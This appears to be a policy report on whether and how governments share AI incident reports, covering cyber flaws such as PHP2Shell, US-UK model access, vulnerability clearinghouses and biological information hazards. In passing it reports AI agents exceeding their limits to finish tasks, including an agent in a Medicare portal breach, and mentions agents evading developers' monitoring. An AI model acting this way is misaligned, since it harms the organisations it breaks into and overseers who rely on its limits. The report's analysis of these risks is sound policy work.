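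Discovery that takes 13 years is a weak deterrent. If a discovery ends the exchange 13 rounds later than in the basic model, the discovery rate needed to deter concealment when *c* = 1 rises from 6% to at least 22%, and when *c* = 2.5 no rate is high enough. Governments would be equally unlikely to report an incident that exposed a secret military AI programme, so members would not fully comply with an agreement that claimed to cover such programmes. Outsiders would also find an AI incident harder to reconstruct. Meselson's team could use wind records and the victims' addresses, which Soviet officials had not fabricated, but the main evidence of what an AI agent did is often a log that its developer controls.

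### Britain's access to American models

Distrust also limits what close allies share. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called, and its American counterpart agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research and model access, according to AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

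In June, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the American government had barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. The American government relaxed some of these controls in July. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave the model only to American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

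On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The reach of the request is uncertain. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

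A senior American official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration did not accuse Britain of dishonesty or carelessness. Its concern is understandable, since a model that finds weaknesses in software finds them in American software too. But officials could treat incident reports the same way, repairing American systems before warning allies. An ally that used the same software would then stay exposed until the American repairs were finished.

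On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He also said that two government trials had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, which suggests how much Britain stood to lose if the request had remained in place.

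This case shows a flaw in the model's punishment. Honest reporting depends on each side being able to end the exchange, and Britain could hardly threaten to do that, because it would lose far more than the United States. Narayan came close to admitting this when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change went further in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, calling any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

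McBride's view fits the events of June to September better than those of October. The United States gave way within about three weeks of the first press report, even though Britain had little to threaten it with. AISI's skill may have helped, since American developers learn about their own models from its tests. Still, it is hard to plan around a partner that restricts and restores access at will. An institute that may lose access to the next model cannot promise to warn other governments about that model's dangers.

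### When a report is also an accusation

Reporting is even harder when the sender believes the receiver caused the incident. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that misused its models to target about 30 organisations. The company made the case public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind the campaign, which it named GTG-1002.

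Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic's public report did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

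Anthropic had good reasons for leaving out details. Naming the targets could have harmed them, and explaining how it identified the hackers could have taught them to avoid being identified again. But the omissions let China dismiss the accusation without addressing any specifics. More evidence would have made the report more convincing to outsiders and also more useful to the hackers.

The denial tells outsiders little, because China's foreign ministry answers most such accusations in the same way and could do so whether or not they were true. When agencies from several countries issued a joint warning in 2025 about Chinese state-sponsored hackers, the ministry condemned "disinformation out of political agenda" in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025). In July 2026 it rejected a claim about the Paraguayan government's computers. In September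 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused four Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and the ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears", as La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports.

Separating the warning from the accusation solves part of the problem. A government can tell potential victims what to look for and what to repair without naming a culprit, then share its suspicions with close allies through intelligence channels. The warning is less useful without a name, because defenders who know the attacker can better guess what it wants. Separation also does not help in dealing with China itself, because if the accusation is right, the hackers will learn from even an unnamed warning that they have been detected.

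Control incidents are a more promising subject for rivals, because by definition nobody directed the agent, so a government can report one without accusing anyone of hostile intent. But the government receiving the report has to believe that nobody directed the agent, and a spy service caught in a foreign network could claim that an AI agent had strayed there by itself. If Chinese officials found a Claude model in a ministry's network, they would have particular reason to doubt an assurance that nobody had sent it. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

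The timing of the notice can make such an assurance more credible. A spy who announces an intrusion before the victim notices it gives up the access, so a liar has more to lose from early notice than someone telling the truth. A notice adds no credibility if it comes after the victim has found the intruder, or months after the intrusion, when a spy would have finished. OpenAI's message to Australia came before officials had noticed anything, but 12 weeks after the breach. A rival government would probably have been more suspicious of that delay than Australia was.

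### What rivals could work on together

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, although President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Some critics of cooperation go further, arguing that any exchange gives a rival an advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

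The incentive model can include the critics' view if a government is assumed to count half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the discovery rate needed for honest reporting then rises from 6% to 28%. If the government counts all of its rival's gain as a loss, no rate is high enough, because an exchange that benefits both sides equally leaves neither further ahead.

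That extreme position makes sense only if a rival's safety never helps anyone else. Agents cross borders, so a Chinese developer that learns to build a better sandbox also makes American networks safer. The critics have a much stronger case when the lesson concerns what a model can do or how a developer trained it than when it concerns containment, since the rival may gain capability along with safety.

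*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four dangers of cooperation. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The paper then rates four areas of research on each danger.

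| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols, including incident standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
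| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues count as protocols a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what information to share, with whom, and what type and size of incident triggers sharing. Rivals could agree on all of this without disclosing any incidents. Governments could use standards to favour their own companies, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this risk manageable.

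These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. They rate the risk of agreeing on a standard reporting form, while the fears described above are about filling it in. A completed report on a cyber incident could reveal a country's defences and a model's abilities. That makes it closer to evaluations, where Bucknall and colleagues see a moderate risk of exposing sensitive information. The low risk of agreeing on a form is therefore not evidence that governments will use it.

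The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing a safety lesson while keeping sensitive details secret. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Much advice on containing AI agents may meet the same two conditions, since a government can recommend cutting a test environment off from the internet without describing the model inside it.

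The Open Skies Treaty is a possible model for how rivals could check each other's reports. Its members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. An AI equivalent might let a foreign inspector confirm that a developer had closed a particular security gap, without the inspector reading the developer's logs or examining its model. Bucknall and colleagues rate research on such verification as relatively safe, but they warn that a rival could build a hidden flaw into a jointly designed tool and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

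## What makes a report on a cyber incident dangerous to share?

A report on a cyber incident is dangerous to share when it describes a weakness that other systems still have. This is true even between governments that trust each other completely, because an honest partner can still lose a document or show it to someone careless. But some parts of a report are much riskier than others, and most of the risk fades as owners repair their systems.

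### The parts of a report

| Part | How it helps a defender | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The target | The victim can respond, and similar organisations know to check | It points to a system that may still be open |
| The flaw | The software's maker can repair it, and owners can look for systems that have it | It may give access to every system that still has it |
| The agent's behaviour | Developers learn which limits failed and what to watch for | Usually little, unless it shows how to make an agent misbehave |
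| The traces left behind | Others can search their own records for the same intruder | Intruders learn what gave them away |
| The remedy | Owners can close the hole | Comparing the repaired software with the old version can reveal the flaw |

The most dangerous part of an incident report to share is the description of the flaw. The traces attackers leave behind mostly help defenders, and a report that omits them can falsely reassure victims. In autumn 2026 attackers used three flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to break into organisations' networks. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack, told Ivanti and published traces that other customers could look for. According to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), CISA told federal agencies to investigate for break-ins as well as repair their systems, because a repair keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove those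 already inside. Publishing the traces did defenders little harm, since Volexity had already disrupted the operation and the attackers presumably knew it.

A software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In 2026, researchers using AI tools found two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70% of the world's websites. This was not a control incident, because no AI agent had strayed, but the people involved faced the same problem of whom to tell and when. PHP's maintainers sent the fix in confidence to the companies that distribute the language, so that all of them could release it at 2 p.m. UTC on 21 October. One of these companies, Chainguard, released its fixed version more than six hours early. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the security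 work, complained that "any attacker could now study the fix" while other users were still waiting for it.

Even the name of the software may now be a sensitive detail. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) relays an account from Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. He says that one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the same problem itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. This is Lorenc's own account, and Chainguard has more expertise than most attackers, but a spy service could run the same search. An early warning that only names a product is fairly safe to share once a fix exists, but before then the name may be enough for a capable attacker to find the flaw.

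### From discovery to repair

A flaw is dangerous from its discovery until the last owner installs the fix, so a detail that is harmful to share today can be useful to share next month. The Medicare statistics portal had one owner, which took it offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September. An exact description of the portal's weakness could have helped a thief break in that morning. After the shutdown, the description was useful mainly to people who ran similar portals or wanted to attack them.

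Deciding when to share details is harder when software has many owners, because each of them stays vulnerable until they install the fix. The security firm Calif reported the PHP flaws on 11 August, and the fix came out 71 days later. (An audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, but the maintainers struggled to agree on a repair that would not break other software.) During those 71 days, most website owners could have done little with the details except block some attacks or go offline. Once the fix was out, they needed to know as much as possible about which systems to repair and how to check them.

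Many organisations will take a long time to install a fix, and some will never finish. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a fix. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) relays broader figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32, and they fully repaired only 26% of such flaws. GitLab sells tools for this work, so it has a reason to choose alarming numbers. If the median is about right, a government that shared every detail a month after the fix came out would do so before a typical organisation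 had finished its repairs.

Some governments are trying to shorten the wait. A new CISA directive gives American federal agencies as little as three days to repair the worst flaws, and for PHP the agency set a deadline of 29 October, eight days after the release. Neither deadline binds foreign ministries or private companies in general. To judge when a detail has become safe to share, a sender therefore has to ask how many of the recipient's systems still have the flaw, rather than rely on a fixed delay of 30 or 60 days.

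### How much has AI shortened the window?

Attackers now try to exploit a flaw almost as soon as they hear of it. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fix.

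The PHP Foundation had found no working attack by the time it released the fix. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) described millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws were harder to exploit on real websites than in a demonstration. More break-ins may still come to light.

The Cloudflare figures also don't show that AI made the attackers faster. Attackers began scanning for a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. There is better evidence that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits all found the same PHP flaws during their own audits, Greig reports. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn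 a relatively minor weakness in a common product into one that let an attacker run code, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. In the original PHP research, though, a human chose where to look.

Faster discovery weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers are more likely to find a flaw that defenders are keeping secret. But faster discovery does not speed up the slowest step, getting millions of owners to install a repair. AI can also help write repairs, but PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks to produce one even after researchers had told them what was wrong.

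### The odds of a leak

Suppose each recipient of a report has a 1% chance of leaking it within the window, independently of the others. With *N* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 5% for five recipients, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100.

These odds alone aren't enough to decide whether to share a warning, because the warning also prevents harm. Suppose attackers are already using a flaw and each country that receives a warning avoids one break-in. The table compares two leaks, one that would cause 50 extra break-ins worldwide and one that would cause 300. All the break-in figures are invented.

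| | 20 countries warned | 100 countries warned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 18% | 63% |
| Break-ins prevented by the warning | 20 | 100 |
| Expected break-ins from a leak that would cause 50 | 9 | 32 |
| Expected break-ins from a leak that would cause 300 | 55 | 190 |

If a leak would cause 50 break-ins, warning 20 countries is worthwhile and warning 100 is better. If a leak would cause 300, warning either group does more harm than good, and the sender should tell only the software's maker until a fix is ready.

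Warning 100 countries can do more good than harm even when warning 20 would not, despite the 63% chance of a leak. The benefit of warning 20 outweighs the harm if a leak would cause fewer than about 110 break-ins, while for 100 the limit is about 158. The first recipient adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak, but the hundredth adds only about 0.4 points, because the other 99 would probably have leaked the secret anyway. The longer list's advantage shrinks if the sender warns the most exposed countries first, because later recipients then gain less.

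The danger of sharing a report depends greatly on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If they don't, a warning prevents little harm during the window, and its main effect is to add the risk of a leak. But after a control incident, at least one AI agent has found the flaw without help, so other agents and people may well find it too. If there is a 40% chance that attackers will discover the flaw on their own within the window, a leak makes a difference only in the other 60% of cases. Warning 20 countries then raises the chance that attackers learn of the flaw by 11 percentage points instead of 18.

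The formula also assumes that the sender knows how many people have the information. Close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo when the news leaked, though the leak may not have come from any of them. On 20 October a self-employed consultant wrote about the coming fixes on the forum Hacker News. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP* (2026) relays the consultant's explanation that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said there was no embargo. The warning had reached people who did not know about the embargo. Calif, which had reported the flaws, also mistakenly published a video of a working attack.

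If each of 20 recipients tells five other people, 120 people will have the report, and if each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 70%. A ministry that warns every hospital in its country will tell far more than five people. Originator control would limit the spread but leave the hospitals unwarned.

Recipients can also disagree about when an embargo ends. PHP's maintainers had reserved the right to release the fix early if the details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. Lorenc says Chainguard went ahead because several security vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and trying. Barnes sides with Adermann because someone is always probing, so an embargo that probing could end would never last. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the industry's sharing rules are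 not legally binding and work only because participants want them to. Governments could have the same dispute, so they need to agree in advance who may end an embargo and on what evidence.

A warning can cause disruption even if it contains no secrets. Once the PHP flaws had leaked, governments could warn people without revealing anything new. Before a fix existed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, told organisations to prepare to install it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). CERT-EU added that those unable to install it at once should consider cutting their websites off from the internet. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites offline, as did the Australian Signals Directorate, whose site carried its own advice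 about the flaws. Few break-ins have been confirmed, so nobody can say how much of this disruption was necessary.

### Governments that collect flaws

A government that receives a report on an unrepaired flaw may also choose to exploit the flaw. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from ten departments and agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. The NSA, which both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones, runs the secretariat.

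Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the officials consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. They weigh this against what the United States would gain from using the flaw, and consider the effect on companies and allies. They can also disclose a flaw only in part, by telling allied governments in secret or giving out protective advice without describing the flaw. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten it had previously kept secret, but it did not say how many others it was holding.

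Details of a software flaw can leak even when a government keeps them secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company, which issued a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, when the fix had been available for 59 days, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. A single agency had originally held the secret, so a short list of recipients did not prevent the leak.

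Governments that share incident reports with Washington would want to know whether a flaw described in a report could end up in the VEP. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, VEP officials do not rule on flaws reported to that agency under its disclosure policy. CISA works with the maker on a fix and may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach a maker that doesn't respond. But under the American practices for control incidents, developers are asked to report to NIST and the NSA. A written promise to treat flaws in those reports the same way would take little effort and would remove a reason for foreign developers and governments to withhold reports.

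Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported the Log4j flaw, which one of its engineers had found, to the software's maintainers abroad without promptly telling the ministry.

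The Chinese government presents the rules as a way to get flaws repaired quickly, and they do require companies to fix their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act likewise makes manufacturers report flaws to public authorities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. China's rules also cover flaws nobody else knows about, which are the most valuable to a spy. In 2023 the researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced routes by which reports could pass from the industry ministry to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. These routes do not prove that spies used any particular report. But anyone who warns a Chinese company about an unrepaired flaw in its product has to assume that the Chinese government will have the details within two days. The ban on telling foreigners also limits what a Chinese laboratory could say about a flaw its own agent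 found.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws before the fixes come out, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They included groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state. The attacks began a day before Microsoft released its first fix and soon after programme members had received details of the flaws. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them.

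In August, Microsoft stopped giving early demonstration code to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China. These companies would instead receive a general written description when the fix was released. Microsoft did not publicly confirm that a member had leaked anything, and there were other possible explanations. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and the first fix was incomplete, so attackers could have learned from that fix after its release.

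The decision made sense even without proof. Microsoft had reason to think that some recipients' chance of leaking was well above 1%, and by the same leak calculation, 20 recipients at 5% each give a 64% chance of a leak. The change reduced what the Chinese security firms could leak without expelling them. But because the rule was based on a country's laws, it treated careful and careless companies alike, and their customers, who use Microsoft's software too and had done nothing wrong, now get protection later.

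### Gold Eagle

The United States has built a clearinghouse to sort the many flaws that AI tools are finding. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and sends the most urgent to whoever can repair them. It also uses frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

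Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) explains that anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, through an existing platform called VINCE. Taking part is voluntary, and companies look mainly to the 2015 information-sharing Act for legal protection. Gold Eagle does not handle incidents, so a developer whose agent broke into a company through an unknown flaw would report the flaw to Gold Eagle and the break-in elsewhere. This could separate the flaw from the account of how the agent came to use it.

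No foreign government is publicly known to take part in the Gold Eagle initiative. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) mentions American agencies and industry partners, and quotes an official on "cementing American AI dominance". A foreign ministry could submit a flaw through VINCE and read what appears there publicly, but it isn't known to have early access or any say in which flaws are handled first. American officials may pass findings to allies privately. CISA wants other governments to help run the separate CVE programme, which gives each known flaw a common number. MeriTalk reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, hopes this will avoid a "fractured vulnerability ecosystem".

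By late October, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. A collection of unrepaired flaws that large would be valuable to any spy service, which is a good reason to limit who can see it. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained how it would protect this information, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026).

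The same article quotes Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who argues that the bottleneck "was never knowing about more bugs" but having the people to fix them. Gazlay similarly thinks most flaws can safely be ignored. If they are right, allies have little use for the whole collection and need a short list of the flaws that attackers are using or soon will be, preferably with fixes. A short list would also be easier to protect.

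### When there is nothing to patch

After the Medicare breach, Services Australia could close the weakness in the portal, but it could not fix the other part of the problem, an agent that would exceed its limits to finish a task. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says such failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic". The same agent may misbehave once and then behave well the next hundred times, so a developer can't easily tell whether a fix has worked.

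Waiting for the fix therefore makes little sense as a rule for reports on a model's behaviour. Everyone knew the hour at which the PHP fix would come out, but nobody can predict when a model will stop doing something it does only occasionally. A government that waited for that might never share the report.

An account of how an AI agent behaved is usually less useful to an attacker than details of a software flaw. A criminal who wants an agent to break into a company can ask it to, and gains little from learning that another agent once did so unprompted. The exceptions are accounts of how an agent avoided its developer's monitoring, or of what reliably makes it misbehave. Someone could use these to misdirect an agent, and they stay dangerous for as long as similar models are in use, which may be longer than it takes to repair a software flaw.

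A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, while PHP's maintainers had to wait for the owners of millions of systems to update. But if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version, so warning those users matters as much as it did with PHP.

A developer that can repair everything itself has little reason to tell anyone. Atlantic Council researchers found, for example, that cloud computing companies do not disclose all the flaws that require no action from customers, and that there is no mechanism for checking whether other companies have the same flaw. Cloud services built separately can still have similar flaws because they share components or designs. AI developers also use similar training methods, so if one developer quietly fixes a behaviour in its agents, a competitor's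 agents may still have it, including in another country.

Governments could often share this part of a report while the details of a software flaw are still secret. For example, open-source maintainers who hear about the false identities in the British tests can check newcomers more carefully. Human fraudsters would learn nothing new, because they have long used the same trick.

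## What makes a report on a biological incident dangerous to share?

A report on a biological incident can stay dangerous for years because nobody can install a fix that makes the knowledge in it harmless. Services Australia could take its portal offline, but an account of how to make a virus deadlier would remain useful to an attacker at least until doctors had a vaccine or treatment.

### Four kinds of event

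| Event | Who could act on a report | What a careless report could give away |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a model for help with a pathogen | Police and other developers | What the user wanted and how far the answer went |
| A safeguard fails to block such help | Developers with similar safeguards | How to get past the safeguard |
| A test shows that a model can give dangerous help | Developers and officials who plan defences | Which topics the model knows well |
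| An AI-designed sequence passes a DNA supplier's checks | Suppliers and the makers of their screening software | Which orders would get through |

Governments may never hear about the first of these. Mediafax's *WSJ*, citing a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but it did not alert the authorities. One of them had also written about killing their parents. People familiar with such requests could not tell whether the requests came from would-be attackers or people testing the chatbots. No US federal rule requires companies to report them.

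Findings about what AI models can do reach the public more often, usually through the testers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that a chatbot tested by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a large transit system. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers repeat public information and do not enable real harm. Relman asked the New York Times not to name the pathogen, according to LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*.

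No biological attack that relied on AI is publicly known. The alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues examined was a near miss. The most detailed public account of possible misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026. It describes five cases in which researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models used them anyway, for work that could support biological weapons.

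In one case in May, Anthropic's classifier (a filter that blocks dangerous requests) blocked a user's request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other affected AI companies and "government authorities". The operator of the platform behind the request returned within days and later sent biology questions to competitors' more permissive models.

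Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, since similar research can lead to vaccines. It found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in one 30-day period, according to the broadcaster KEYT. The company left out the names of countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists. A health ministry could therefore learn from the published account that someone wanted to enhance chikungunya, but not that this was happening in a neighbouring country. The governments that Anthropic told privately may know more, but the company has not named them.

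### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Philosophers and biosecurity researchers call this problem an *information hazard*, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition covers only true information, so it excludes false reports and propaganda.

*Types of information hazards* lists three of Bostrom's subtypes that apply to incident reports. A *data hazard* is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to information that is already public, because readers learn which part of it matters. Deleting the technical details from a report removes the data hazard but can leave the other two.

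Expressing concern about a type of weapon has encouraged others to pursue it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite evidence that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. They also trace Japan's interest in biological weapons before the Second World War partly to the international agreement that condemned them, which Japan took as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful. A government that announces concern about the misuse of a particular pathogen may have the same effect.

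A biological secret also has to be kept much longer than a software secret. If 20 recipients each have a 1% chance a year of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 18% in the first year, as in the cyber example, but 87% over ten years. The later years hardly matter for a software flaw once most owners have installed the fix, but biological threats have no comparable fix. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took about 11 months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Chikungunya, which scientists have known since the 1950s, still has no licensed treatment.

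Officials also have very little experience to go on. Aviation and nuclear investigators have decades of reports to learn from, but there have been no known AI-enabled biological attacks. A cybersecurity agency can guess how many break-ins a leaked flaw would cause by looking at earlier leaks. Officials can't do this for a leaked biological finding, which could cause anything from no harm to a pandemic.

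The danger also depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easily discovered hazard does little damage if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they already know about it or soon will. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, even an easy discovery can be worth hiding, since many of them could not make it alone. AI weakens this case for secrecy to the extent that models can help unskilled people make such discoveries themselves.

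### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to share a biological finding without its dangerous details failed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September and submitted his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

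The US government, which had funded both teams, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. The *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), released on 20 December, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Health officials would then learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain until then, without the papers showing would-be attackers how to adapt it.

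This plan needed a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate use for them, mainly flu researchers and health officials in countries where the virus was circulating. Nobody had one ready. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wrote only that a mechanism raised "complex questions", many of them legal. Several of the obstacles are easy to identify:

- *There was no suitable legal category.* American policy since 1985 had been to keep basic research unrestricted and to classify the exceptions. Classification would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who needed the details, while an unclassified file in a government office might have been open to a freedom of information request.
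- *Two countries' laws applied.* The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad.
- *Somebody had to choose the recipients.* Fouchier had worked from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had already withheld virus samples because it thought the exchange was unfair. A list of approved readers drawn up in Washington would have revived that complaint.
- *A useful list would have been long.* With 100 recipients at 1% each, a leak is more likely than not.

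Meanwhile the case for redaction weakened. The teams presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting in February 2012, and the WHO then advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The teams revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, heard a classified briefing and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's after some clarifications.

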